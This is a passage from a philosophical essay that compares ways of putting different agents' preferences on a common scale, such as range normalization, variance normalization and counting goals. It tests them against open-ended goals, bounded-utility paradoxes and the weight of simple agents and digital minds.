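|---|---|---|
| Always by coin toss | 50% | 2 |
| Range normalization | 75% | 2.28 |
| Variance normalization | 71% | 2.38 |
| Every goal counts 1 | 62% | 2.49 |

If the planner ignored the four-goal agent, the one-goal agent would still have only a 75% chance of achieving its goal, because half the time it is indifferent between the two outcomes. So under range normalization, the four-goal agent almost never prevents the one-goal agent from achieving its goal. If the planner ignored the one-goal agent, the four-goal agent would achieve 2.55 goals on average.

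Switching from range to variance normalization doubles the four-goal agent's total stake and the weight of each of its goals, and raises its average by a tenth of a goal. It then has a larger stake than the one-goal agent, a smaller weight per goal and the same say. "Weight" can refer to any of these three, so two people who disagree about whether more goals add weight may only be using the word differently.

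### What counts as one goal

To count an agent's goals, we have to know where one ends and the next begins. Suppose the one-goal agent's lighthouse is lit or dark for a whole season at a time, and some agent cares equally about each season. We could describe this agent as having one goal (keeping the lighthouse lit for as much of the year as possible), four seasonal goals or twelve monthly goals. Its choices are the same under all three descriptions, and so are its utilities up to zero point and unit, so every normalization rule gives it the same weight under each. But if each goal counts 1, its total stake is 1, 4 or 12, depending on the description.

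An agent's choices between gambles can rule out some descriptions of its goals. An agent that wants only an unbroken year of light gets nothing from two lit seasons, so it would trade them for even the smallest chance of all four. An agent with four equal goals, one for each season, would want at least an even chance of all four. The first agent therefore has one goal with four parts, not four goals. But an agent with four equal seasonal goals would make the same choices as an agent with one goal that can be satisfied a quarter at a time, so gambles can't be used to distinguish them.

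Totalists can answer that a yearly wish of strength 1 is the same as four seasonal wishes of strength 0.25, because they add up strengths. This works as long as they list each part once. Hemmerich's formulas add up an agent's desires for "features" of an outcome, so someone who lists both the year and its seasons as features will count each season's light twice.

*Desiring Each Good* (2010) raises this problem for utilitarians by asking what a utilitarian wants for Sally, whom he has never heard of. He can't have a particular desire about Sally, so he seems to need a general desire for the total welfare of people like her. If he also has a particular desire for the welfare of Tom, whom he knows, we have to leave Tom out of the total to avoid counting him twice. If we then gave each desire a weight of 1, we would credit the utilitarian with another goal every time he met someone, although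 he would rank outcomes just as he did before.

Counting means as goals raises a similar problem. In an example from *Theorizing About Desire* (2008), a prisoner wants to escape and wants a hacksaw because he thinks it will help. He could get the hacksaw but find it useless, get it and escape, or escape without it. If the hacksaw counts as a separate goal, staying in prison with a useless hacksaw satisfies as many of his desires as escaping without one. The post counts only ultimate desires, which are for things wanted for their own sake. Utility functions give the same result without a special rule. The prisoner doesn't care whether he escapes with or without a hacksaw, so both outcomes get the same number.

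A reader of the post replied that the prisoner doesn't ultimately want to escape either. He wants to be with his wife and children, and perhaps he wants that only because it would make his life good. If so, everyone has one ultimate goal, and counting goals would give every agent the same total stake. But a desire theory can't accept this, because it says that a good life consists in getting what you ultimately want. Someone who ultimately wanted only a good life would then ultimately want only to get what they ultimately want. The post's author suggests a better test, which is whether having got something might console you on your deathbed if everything else had gone wrong. Having had time with his family might console the prisoner in this way, but having got the hacksaw wouldn't.

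A rough test of whether something is a separate goal is whether it would still be worth having if everything else failed. Each of the four-goal agent's goals passes, because it adds the same amount whichever of the others succeed. The lit seasons also pass for the agent that cares about each of them, and so do the months. The test therefore excludes means, but it doesn't determine how finely to divide the ends.

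Another approach treats everything an agent wants as one goal. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), which tries to define preferences for any physical structure, calls a structure's whole utility function its goal. It suggests keeping utilities within an interval such as 0 to 1, partly to allow for normalization and partly to avoid infinite utilities. The same limits would then apply to a structure with four wishes as to a structure with one. The paper sets aside the problem of comparing utilities and expresses the hope that treating all individuals alike when working out their utility functions is fair enough.

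### Goals that succeed or fail together

The square-root result depends on the goals being independent. Suppose the four-goal agent wants four bridges to stay open. If four towns each decide on their own bridge, the agent's total stake under variance normalization is 2. If one minister decides on all four together, the agent gets either 4 or 0. The standard deviation is then 2, each bridge counts 0.25, and the total stake falls to 1. The four bridges then count as one goal, and the variance rule gives the same result as the range rule.

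In between, the answer depends on how closely the goals are linked. If every pair has a correlation of r, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together, the total stake is

√(n / (1 + (n − 1) r)).

With four goals and a correlation of 0.2, the total stake is about 1.58. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it can never exceed about 3.2, however many goals the agent has. Most of what a person wants depends on a few shared causes, such as health, money and peace, so the total stake of a person with many interests is probably much less than the square root of the number of their goals.

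If goals conflict, the total stake rises instead. With a correlation of −0.2 between goals, the four-goal agent's total stake is about 3.2, because its successes and failures tend to cancel out, so its utilities usually stay close to their average.

Awkwardly, variance normalization doubles the agent's total stake if the minister hands the decisions to the towns, even though the agent cares about each bridge just as much either way. A defender can reply that the rule is meant to equalize influence, and that an agent who will get either everything or nothing already stands to gain or lose a great deal. But if the aim is to measure how much the bridges matter to the agent, it is hard to see why the result should depend on who decides.

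### Agents with no exchange rate among their own goals

The four-goal agent weighs its goals equally, but some agents don't weigh theirs at all. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying home with his mother. He doesn't prefer either option, but he doesn't find them equally good. If he did, any small improvement to one would settle the matter, but he would still be torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

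If an agent neither ranks two options nor finds them equal, no single utility function can represent its preferences. A utility function assigns each option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A normalization rule therefore has no single utility function to rescale.

Wang argues that AI agents built to maximize a score can't be in the student's position. The planning software in a self-driving car combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one number, using weights that engineers choose by running test scenarios. We could normalize this utility function, but nobody claims that its weights are a defensible judgement about how to share out risk, so the normalized version would treat weights chosen for the engineers' convenience as if they measured the strength of a preference.

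For the student, Wang draws on a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who think of a torn person as a jury. Each juror ranks all the options using one permissible way of weighing the person's goals, and the person prefers one option to another only if the jurors agree. Wang suggests building AI agents in a similar way, with several scoring systems that weigh the objectives slightly differently. A choice would count as hard if the systems disagreed about it.

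The jury also offers a way to compare such an agent with others. We can normalize each juror's utilities separately and see whether the verdict is always the same. Suppose an agent has two independent goals, and its jurors give each of them anywhere from a third to two-thirds of the total weight. After range normalization, losing one goal costs the agent between 0.33 and 0.67. After variance normalization, it costs between 0.45 and 0.89. Now suppose a plan would cost the agent one of its goals and raise the one-goal agent's chance of success by some amount:

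- If the chance rises by 30 percentage points, the plan is worse for every juror under both rules.
- If it rises by 50 points, the jurors disagree under both.
- If it rises by 80 points, every juror accepts the plan under range normalization, but they disagree under variance normalization.

Even when an agent has no exchange rate between its own goals, we can sometimes compare its preference satisfaction with that of other agents. As with Sen's rough comparisons between people, only some conflicts have a clear answer.

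The rules also require different information. If the four-goal agent had no exchange rate among its goals, its best outcome would still be achieving all four and its worst achieving none. Range normalization would therefore give it a total stake of 1 for every juror, though the weight of each goal would vary between jurors. Under variance normalization, the total stake would range from 1, for a juror who cares about only one of the goals, to 2, for a juror who cares about them equally. Counting each goal as 1 would fix both the total stake and the weight of each goal, but only by giving the agent an exchange rate that it doesn't have.

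### What each side says against the others

People who count goals object strongly to the normalization rules because new interests reduce the weight of old ones. Suppose Rosa cares only about her garden. A neighbour wants to build on it, and the building is worth 0.4 to him on the common scale. The garden counts 1, so he shouldn't build. Then Rosa takes up chess, singing and Welsh, and comes to care about each as much as the garden. Under range normalization the garden now counts 0.25, so the neighbour should build. Rosa loves the garden as much as ever, and it seems unfair that she should lose it because she took up other interests. Under variance normalization the garden counts 0.5, which is enough to save it, but if she added three more equal interests, for seven in all, it would count less than 0.4.

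A defender of range normalization can answer that Rosa's situation has changed. Losing the garden used to mean losing everything she cared about, and now she would still have three-quarters of it. I find this convincing as an account of how well her life is going overall, but much less so as an account of how much she wants the garden.

Dilution also gives people a reason to hide some of their interests. Suppose each of Rosa's conflicts involves one interest, and her chance of winning is proportional to that interest's weight. If she pretends to care only about the garden, its weight returns to 1 and her other interests count for nothing. Under range normalization, pretending helps her if more than a quarter of her conflicts will be about the garden; under variance normalization, the threshold is half. If every goal counts 1, pretending gains her nothing, but she can gain by describing the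 garden as four separate flower beds.

The main objection to counting goals is that the results depend on how we list them, and nothing in the agent's behaviour fixes the list. Adding up the strengths of the goals instead avoids this problem in principle, but we would have to know those strengths. Counting also gives more weight to agents that acquire more desires, including trivial ones such as Gertrude's desires to have lived past various birthdays.

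Normalization has a matching weakness, because it depends on how we list the agents. Suppose each member of a family of four has one wish, and the wishes are independent. If we treat them as four agents, their total stake is 4 under every rule in the table. If we treat the household as one agent with four goals, its stake is 4 when every goal counts 1, but only 2 under variance normalization and 1 under range normalization. A family should clearly count as four agents, since its members are separate people, but the right count is less obvious for a company, or for any agent that could divide into several. People who think satisfied preferences matter wherever they occur will see no reason for the boundary between agents to make a difference, while those who think we owe fairness to each agent will say the boundary is what matters.

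Theories of welfare don't settle the dispute, because totalism and proportionalism both face serious objections. Knowing how strongly each agent wants each thing might help more. If each of the four-goal agent's desires is as intense as the one-goal agent's, a factually accurate scale should give the four-goal agent a total stake of 4. If the four-goal agent instead divides a fixed amount of concern among its goals, its total should be 1.

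In *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, Pruss (2025) argues that comparing desires across agents seems to require some kind of mental intensity, and he doubts that anyone can put numbers on it. Orderly choices between gambles give us reason to think that preferences have a numerical structure, but we have no similar reason to think that intensities do. If he is right, the claim that the five goals are equally strong has no definite meaning, and neither does the 4 in the top row of the table. The range and variance rules don't need intensities, so they would still be fair procedures.

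## Goals without an upper limit, and which outcomes to count

The range and variance rules can assign a weight to the four-goal agent because its sixteen possible outcomes have known probabilities. For the open-ended agent, someone has to choose how many units are possible and how likely each number is, and the agent's weight depends heavily on that choice.

### How a longer horizon shrinks each unit

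Suppose the open-ended agent could get any number of units from 0 to N, all equally probable. The one-goal agent's goal again counts 1 and has a 50% chance of success. Range normalization gives both agents a total stake of 1, so each unit counts 1/N. The variance rule equalizes the two agents' standard deviations. Measured in units, the open-ended agent's is √(N(N + 2)/12), or about N/3.46 when N is large. The one-goal agent's is 0.5, so each unit counts about 0.5 × 3.46/N, or 1.73/N.

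If 100 units are possible, ten extra units count 0.1 under range normalization and 0.17 under variance normalization. If a million are possible, they count 0.00001 and 0.000017. The open-ended agent's total stake stays at about 1 under the first rule and 1.73 under the second, so each unit counts for less as more become possible. If a planner discovers that far more units are possible than anyone thought, the agent's claim to ten of them almost disappears. An agent with limitless wants therefore loses nearly every ordinary conflict, rather than overriding everyone else as one might have feared.

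A defender can say that ten units really are trivial to an agent that might get a million, since it would give them up for any chance above one in 100,000 of getting the whole million. A defender of range normalization made the same reply about Rosa's garden, and it has the same weakness here. We learn how ten units compare with everything the agent could have, but not how much the agent wants them.

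The result is different for an agent whose satisfaction levels off. Suppose its first unit gives it half of the satisfaction it could ever get, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so that its utility for k units is 1 − 1/2^k. This agent has no best outcome either, but its utility never rises above 1. Range normalization can use that limit in place of a best outcome, as Brandl (2020) does in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*. The table shows how much each agent's first unit counts.

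| Largest possible number of units | Open-ended, range | Open-ended, variance | Levelling-off, range | Levelling-off, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 0.5 | 6.9 |

Under the variance rule, a longer horizon makes the levelling-off agent's first unit count more. With 1,000 possible units, nearly all outcomes are almost as good as the limit, so the agent's utilities hardly vary and the rule scales them up. Its first unit then outweighs six one-goal agents, while the other agent's first unit becomes almost worthless. Yet without gambles, the two agents make exactly the same choices, since both always take the larger number of units.

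### When nothing caps the number of units

If the number of units has no limit, the outcomes can't all be equally probable, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Suppose the agent gets no units with probability 1/2, one unit with probability 1/4, and in general k units with probability 1/2^(k+1). The range is infinite. If we cap the number of units and keep raising the cap, the weight that range normalization gives each unit falls towards zero, even though the agent has less than one chance in 2,000 of getting more than ten.

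The variance rule works well in this case. The variance is 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41 and each unit counts 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. Capping the agent at ten units would barely change this, because the rule weights outcomes by their probability and the larger numbers are improbable.

But a variance can be infinite too. Imagine an agent for which each extra unit matters half as much again as the one before, so that its utility for k units is 1.5^k. With the same probabilities as before, its average utility is

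½ × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 2,

but the average of its squared utilities is

½ × (1 + 1.125 + 1.125² + …),

which grows without limit. The variance is therefore infinite. The average gap between two random outcomes is still finite, at 1.6, so we can use mean-difference normalization. The agent's first unit then counts 0.16 and its sixth counts 1.19, more than the one-goal agent's goal. If the utility instead doubled with each unit, even the average would be infinite, and the mean-difference rule would fail as well.

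Just before the variance rule fails, a small change in how steeply an agent's preferences rise can also remove almost all of the agent's weight. If its utility grows by 40% with each unit, the standard deviation is 4.7. At 41.4% growth the standard deviation is 41, so the agent's utilities count about a ninth as much. At 42% growth it is infinite. The proof that equal variance gives agents an equal say avoids such cases by assuming that the relevant averages are finite. An appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example where this assumption fails, because a theory's average influence over all decisions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that grows without limit.

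*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) calculates with such infinities using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … then has the infinite value ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the value 2ω, so we can tell the two apart. Ord assumes that utilities are already comparable, but we could also use hyperreals to set a scale. If the open-ended agent's outcomes ran evenly from 0 to ω, each unit would have a weight of 1/ω under range normalization and 1.73/ω under variance normalization. Two open-ended agents could then have definite weights relative to each other. Against the one-goal agent, however, any finite number of the open-ended agent's units could only break ties. Ord also acknowledges having no principled reason for choosing ω over some other infinite number, such as ω/2. Using ω/2 here would double the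 weight of every unit.

### Whether rational preferences must have a limit

These infinities could not arise if a rational agent's utilities always had an upper and a lower limit. Decision theorists disagree about whether rationality requires such limits.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers you a 99.9% chance of ten years instead, then a slightly smaller chance of a hundred, and so on. Each trade gives you ten times as many years and multiplies the probability by 0.999. Each one looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra years, and you die that night. Any theory must therefore reject one of the trades, accept them all, or deny that "better than" carries over from each trade to the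 next. They call the first kind of theory timid and the second reckless. An agent that maximizes its average utility is timid when its utility has an upper limit and reckless when it doesn't. The open-ended agent is reckless, because every trade multiplies its average number of units by 9.99.

A planner who gives this agent any weight becomes reckless too. Beckstead and Thomas use Harsanyi's theorem to show this for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. If we add up several utility functions with positive weights and one of them has no upper limit, the sum has none either. Suppose each of the open-ended agent's units counts 0.35, as in the example with a variance of 2. A one-in-a-million chance of getting it three million units then counts 1.05, so the planner should give up the one-goal agent's certain success for it. Lowering the weight of each unit only raises the number of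 units required. Under range normalization with a finite cap, the open-ended agent can never gain more than 1.

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports a similar argument by the economist Robert Aumann, who thought that utilities should have limits because otherwise some prize would be so good that you should give up a long and happy life for a tiny chance of it. The paper adds that this argument doesn't work against infinite utilities, because the long and happy life might itself have infinite utility, and there might be nothing better.

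Another problem comes from the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, an open-ended agent who values every dollar equally however many she has. The gamble is worth more to her than any finite sum, although it always pays a finite sum. Lin has a ticket for one such gamble, and a stranger offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket for a second, separate gamble. She pays $50 for a ride to the stranger's house, but when she arrives she learns that the second ticket has paid only $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the second ticket had paid. Russell and Isaacs argue that the standard reasons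 for expected utility theory, such as avoiding plans that are sure to turn out worse than another, count against preferences like Lin's.

Ord thinks that avoiding such puzzles doesn't justify limiting utility, because limits change how we rank ordinary options. For example, someone whose utility has a limit can't hold that each additional happy life adds the same value, however many there are. Ord's method gives the St Petersburg gamble a definite value that is infinite but much smaller than ω. Russell and Isaacs had already objected to any such proposal. If the gamble had some infinite value, a sure thing with that value would be better than every possible prize, and therefore better than the gamble itself, even though the two have equal value.

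Others look for weaker principles. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) argues that utility without limits in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. A commenter on the LessWrong post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* guesses that the paradoxes would disappear if agents only had to rank gambles built up in finitely many steps, which excludes the St Petersburg gamble.

Limits have strange consequences too. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would take you very close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin:

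| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10^10 happy years | An hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10^80 happy years | An hour and a second of misery |

If your utility has such a limit, you should choose the first bet, because the extra 70 zeros are worth less to you than one second of misery. Limits can also make the value of helping people here depend on how well life has gone in distant galaxies, since a universe already close to the limit can't get much better.

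Beckstead and Thomas's objections seem stronger against a theory of what is good than against an agent's preferences. The levelling-off agent may simply not care much about its thousandth unit, and that isn't a mistake. Nor would a proof that rational utilities have limits help the open-ended agent much. An agent that wants each unit equally up to a trillion, and nothing beyond, has a utility function with limits, and range normalization still makes each unit count only a trillionth. A limit ensures that a scale exists, but it doesn't make the scale reasonable. (Some writers assume limits for convenience. Aziz describes normalizing utilities as partly a "trick of the trade", since there is little hope of guaranteeing a good total when utilities have no limits.)

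### This decision or every decision

An agent's weight depends on which outcomes we count, whether its goals are open-ended or limited. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a scale narrow if we calculate it separately for each decision, using only the options in that decision, and broad if we calculate it across all the decisions the parties might face.

With only two options, a narrow scale just counts votes, which is why it can give circular recommendations whichever statistic it uses. They prove this with one person who divides her credence 40%, 30% and 30% among three moral theories, but ten agents make the same point:

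| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of four agents | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Utility for each of three others | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for each of the last three | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 10 |

If the options are A and B, six of the ten agents prefer A, so a narrow scale ranks A higher. If the options are B and C, seven prefer B, and if they are C and A, seven prefer C. A planner who followed these rankings would trade A for C, C for B, and B for A, ending up back at A.

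A broad scale covering all three options avoids the circle. Every agent's utilities are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so range and variance normalization both give the agents equal weight, and B wins with a total of 11. The broad and narrow scales rank only A and B differently. Six agents would gain 1 each from A over B, but the other four would lose 2 each, and the narrow scale doesn't reflect this difference.

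MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't consider the circle decisive. They give more weight to the fact that narrow scales ignore such differences in stakes. They answer the objection that broad scales are hard to apply by saying that they are describing what makes a decision correct, and that people may need a simpler rule in practice.

One way to calculate a broad scale is to pool every conceivable option, as Sepielli suggested, but an option's value may depend on which others are available. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to find the range or variance within each decision, then average across decisions, weighting each by its probability.

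This matters for the open-ended agent. Suppose every decision has two options, and half of all decisions affect the one-goal agent's goal, so its average range is 0.5. For the open-ended agent, the options differ by one unit half the time, two a quarter of the time, three an eighth of the time, and so on. Its average range is 2 units, even though there is no limit to how many could be at stake. Under range normalization, each unit counts 0.25 as much as the one-goal agent's goal, whereas pooling all the outcomes would make it count for nothing. Under variance normalization, each unit counts 0.29 as much. Averaging over decisions bases the agent's weight on how much is typically at stake for it, which seems a better guide than the most it could conceivably get.

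### Goals that almost always fail or almost always succeed

A broad scale requires probabilities, which can matter as much as the preferences. A yes-or-no goal with probability p of success has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 1% or 99%. Variance normalization therefore gives a goal with a 1% or 99% chance of success about five times as much weight as one with a 50% chance.

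| Chance of success | Range | Variance | Mean difference | Median deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 1 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 1% or 99% | 1 | 5.0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 1 | 15.8 | 250 | 500 |

These increases fit the idea of equal say, because an agent with such a goal seldom has anything at stake, but they are harder to accept as a way of helping agents get what they want. Suppose two one-goal agents each want a different lighthouse to stay lit. The one in a sheltered bay has a 50% chance of staying lit, and the one on an exposed rock has a 1% chance. A planner has enough spare oil for one of them, which would raise the first lighthouse's chance to 100% or the second's to 21%. Variance normalization gives the second agent about five times the weight of the first, so the gains count as 0.5 for the sheltered lighthouse and 1 for the exposed one, and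 the oil should go to the exposed rock. Range normalization weights the two agents equally, so the gains count as 0.5 and 0.2, and the oil should go to the sheltered bay. Unless the second agent deserves compensation for its poor prospects, the range rule gives the better answer.

The example also shows why it matters when we assess the probabilities. If a planner used current estimates, an agent would gain weight whenever bad news arrived about its goal. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject current estimates because the scale would then change as the decision-maker learned things and made choices. She might have to choose an option knowing that, judged on the new scale that would result, she would wish she had chosen another. They instead use her fundamental prior, the unchanging probabilities she would assign to the options before considering any evidence.

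It is hard to say what the prior should be, such as how likely a lighthouse is to be lit before we have any evidence. If we list "lit" and "dark" as two equally probable outcomes, the goal counts 1. If we instead list four causes of darkness beside "lit" and treat all five as equally probable, the goal counts 1.25, although nothing about the agent has changed. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave the content of the prior open, saying that some theorists would treat it as a psychological fact about the decision-maker and that others believe in objective constraints on it.

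Options that nobody would take can also affect the weights. In Treutlein's example of a compromise that leaves one party worse off, player 2 has an alternative action that is worse for both players. Treating every combination of actions as equally probable gives the players equal weights. If the alternative instead has a 1% chance and player 1 is still equally likely to concede or not, player 1's weight becomes 2.6 times player 2's. Player 1's utility varies mainly because of the alternative, so making that action improbable reduces the variance and raises player 1's weight. Player 1 should still concede, but now only by 3 to 2.6.

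### Whose probabilities to use

Another reason to use one set of probabilities for everyone is that agents can disagree about what is likely. If we used each agent's own probabilities to set its scale, an agent that put its chance of success at 1% would get five times the weight of one that put it at 50%, and agents would have a reason to understate their chances.

Respecting unanimous preferences doesn't tell us which set of outcomes to use. Brandl describes the economist Philippe Mongin's result that a coherent society which always respects unanimous preferences must adopt one agent's preferences, unless all the agents share the same probabilities or the same utilities. Mongin noted, however, that people can agree for incompatible reasons.

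Suppose Fred and Gina both claim a house, and each is 90% sure that a court would rule in their favour. Each gives winning a utility of 1, losing 0, and a settlement 0.8. Both expect a utility of 0.9 from court, so they prefer it to settling, but only because they disagree about who would win. They can't both be right, and if the case is a toss-up, each would do better to settle.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler responded by requiring society to respect unanimity only about gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They proved that society must then combine the agents' probabilities as well as add up their weighted utilities. Brandl adds further conditions, including that no agent can impose its beliefs on society and that the rule treats all agents alike. The only rule that meets them averages everyone's probabilities equally and adds up their range-normalized utilities.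 Fred and Gina's probabilities average 50%, so court scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the settlement scores 1.6.

The average gives an expert's forecast no more weight than a novice's, which is hard to defend when some agents clearly know more. Brandl's rule at least keeps the disagreement out of the scale, because the range doesn't depend on probabilities, which affect only how society judges its options. Under variance normalization, probabilities affect the scale as well. If one agent puts a lighthouse's chance of staying lit at 1% and another puts it at 50%, the average is 25.5%, and the wish for it to stay lit gets a weight of 1.15. That weight would change whenever one of them read a weather forecast, so we would have to average the agents' priors instead of their current beliefs to keep the scale fixed.

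## Should very simple agents have an equal say?

The range and variance rules depend only on the structure of an agent's preferences, not on what kind of thing the agent is. A thermostat might switch the heating on when a room is below 20°C and off when it is above. If we say it wants the room to be at 20°C, it is a one-goal agent, and its utility function has the same structure as that of a person who wants only one thing.

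Suppose a planner compares the thermostat with a person who has 100 equally important goals, and every goal has an independent 50% chance of success. Range and variance normalization both treat the thermostat like any other agent with one goal. To keep the room at 20°C, the planner should therefore give up as many as 99 of the person's goals under range normalization, or as many as nine under variance normalization.

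### What equal say leaves out

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds that run on computers, some of which might get far more wellbeing than people do from the same resources, for instance because they think faster or feel more intense pleasure. It is less clear how a mind could have superhumanly strong preferences, since multiplying all its utilities by the same positive number wouldn't change its choices. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that equal-say rules mostly stop a mind from outweighing everyone else through the strength of its preferences, but they raise three objections.

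One objection is that these rules ignore psychological complexity, so a digital thermostat may get the same weight as a complex mind. Another is that they ignore emotion and the other signs we use to judge how much people want things. If Ann trembles at the thought of outcome C and Ben shrugs, most of us would conclude that Ann has more at stake, even if the two would make all the same choices. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that answering both objections might require studying which psychological features make a preference strong. That would revive Harsanyi's hope of finding facts about how people's utilities compare.

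Their remaining objection is that equal say ignores bargaining power. An agent that would do well on its own gets the same weight as one with no power and no alternatives, so the first agent may refuse to cooperate, as player 1 would in Treutlein's example. A contractarian would instead base the weights on what the parties would agree to in a real or hypothetical bargain. A thermostat has nothing to offer or withhold, so it would get no weight.

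Shulman and Bostrom worry that weighting agents by their bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". It also gives no guidance to someone who wants to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. A newborn baby has no more to bargain with than a thermostat, so bargaining power can't explain why the baby should count for more.

### A program that prints primes

In a thread under the Effective Altruism Forum post *In which I curate and relate great takes from 80k*, one participant argued that many AI minds may care mainly about the outside world, and that it seems bad to override their concerns just because they aren't about the AI's own mental states. A commenter replied that anyone could write a short program that we can interpret as an agent that wants to print as many different primes as it can and no other numbers. The commenter saw nothing bad about switching it off or making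 it print non-primes, and asked how its desires should weigh against those of other agents.

The program is an open-ended agent, so range normalization needs a limit on the number of primes. If it can print at most 1,000 and we ignore the non-primes, switching it off after 200 primes lowers its final score by 0.8, as much as taking away 80 of the person's 100 goals would lower theirs.

The commenter also asked about a computer virus that makes trillions of copies of itself, each with its own desires. If each copy has a total stake of 1, a trillion copies outweigh eight billion people by 125 to 1, because equal say limits each agent's influence but not the number of agents. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new individual or another instance of the same one. If all the copies of the virus were one individual, they would share a single say. Shulman and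 Bostrom also point out that a designer could make digital minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for someone to press a particular red button once. Under range normalization, if a million minds had that wish, pressing the button would count as much as giving a million people the best outcomes they could have.

Someone else in the thread asked whether plants and bacteria would count too, and the post's author gave two possible responses. We can keep an undemanding notion of preference and accept that a vast number of things matter morally, though few people do. Or we can require preferences to have some complexity or rational structure, although the author doubted that anyone had a satisfying account of what this should be.

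The author quoted the philosopher François Kammerer, who describes a scale of desires. It runs from a bacterium, which may register its surroundings as good or bad, to a person who wants something to thrive and wants to go on wanting that. Kammerer thinks desires like the person's matter more. Another commenter would count anything that seems important to a mind, including pleasures, cravings, goals and moral views. A third concluded that moral standing comes in degrees that would be very hard to quantify.

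### Requiring more of a desire

We could keep the equal scale but apply it to fewer agents. One way is to adopt Heathwood's theory, on which only genuine attraction matters for welfare. Heathwood discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees turned off. If working radios don't appeal to him, he gains nothing by turning them on. The same seems true of the thermostat, since there is no sign that warm rooms appeal to it.

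This distinction also changes what a common scale has to measure. For Heathwood, the strength of a behavioural desire depends on what someone would choose, while the strength of an attraction depends on how much the thing appeals to them. In one of his cases, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you let your friend have it because you think it's the right thing to do. A scale based on choices would count this as a gain for both of you, but on Heathwood's theory you lose out, because you were attracted to eating the slice yourself. So even after excluding thermostats, people who accept his theory can't just normalize everyone else's choices. They need another way to measure strength, even among humans.

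In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in December 2025, Mogensen (2024) also argues that behavioural desire isn't enough. Companies seem to have aims of their own, but few people think Samsung's life can go well or badly. Mogensen proposes that satisfying a desire benefits an agent only if the desire involves a positive emotion, or a similar state, directed at what the agent wants.

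Such states might not be conscious. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they affected how much thirsty people poured and drank. Critics reply that people may have felt something too faint or too brief to report. Mogensen thinks the case for unconscious emotion is reasonable but not conclusive.

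Mogensen's condition would exclude the thermostat. It might also exclude language models without bodies, because several theories hold that emotions involve sensing the state of one's own body, though Mogensen wonders whether these theories apply only to biological minds. But the condition might include fruit flies. When researchers repeatedly simulate a predator passing overhead, flies move and hop more, and they take tens of seconds to calm down. If a fly has desires of the right kind, an equal scale gives it as much say as a person, so excluding the thermostat doesn't solve the problem of simple agents.

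Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would include some agents that Mogensen might exclude. Their paper, *AI Wellbeing*, focuses on language agents, which connect a language model to a memory and a planning system. In 2023, researchers put such agents in a simulated town and gave one the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most leading theories of desire, this agent wants the party to happen. Its behaviour would be hard to explain without that goal, and the goal is stored in its memory, where it affects what the agent does.

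One objection is that some theories would attribute beliefs and desires even to a thermometer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replies that we should attribute them only when doing so explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. By that test, the thermostat probably has no desires, because a description of its switch explains everything it does. The prime-printing program probably fails too, since its code is short enough to explain its output.

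Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't think wellbeing requires consciousness. They describe a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then gains a single constant experience of a plain white visual field. They argue that if satisfying its desires did it no good before, gaining this experience can't change that.

This is a good argument against requiring consciousness of just any kind, but it doesn't show that a desire can benefit someone who feels no attraction to its object. The philosopher Eden Lin thinks attraction in Heathwood's sense partly consists of such a feeling. In a 2026 reply, *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit holds that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, should remain a requirement. By contrast, *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* proposes two theories of which desires are genuine, and both suggest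 that AI systems that can have desires at all can have genuine ones.

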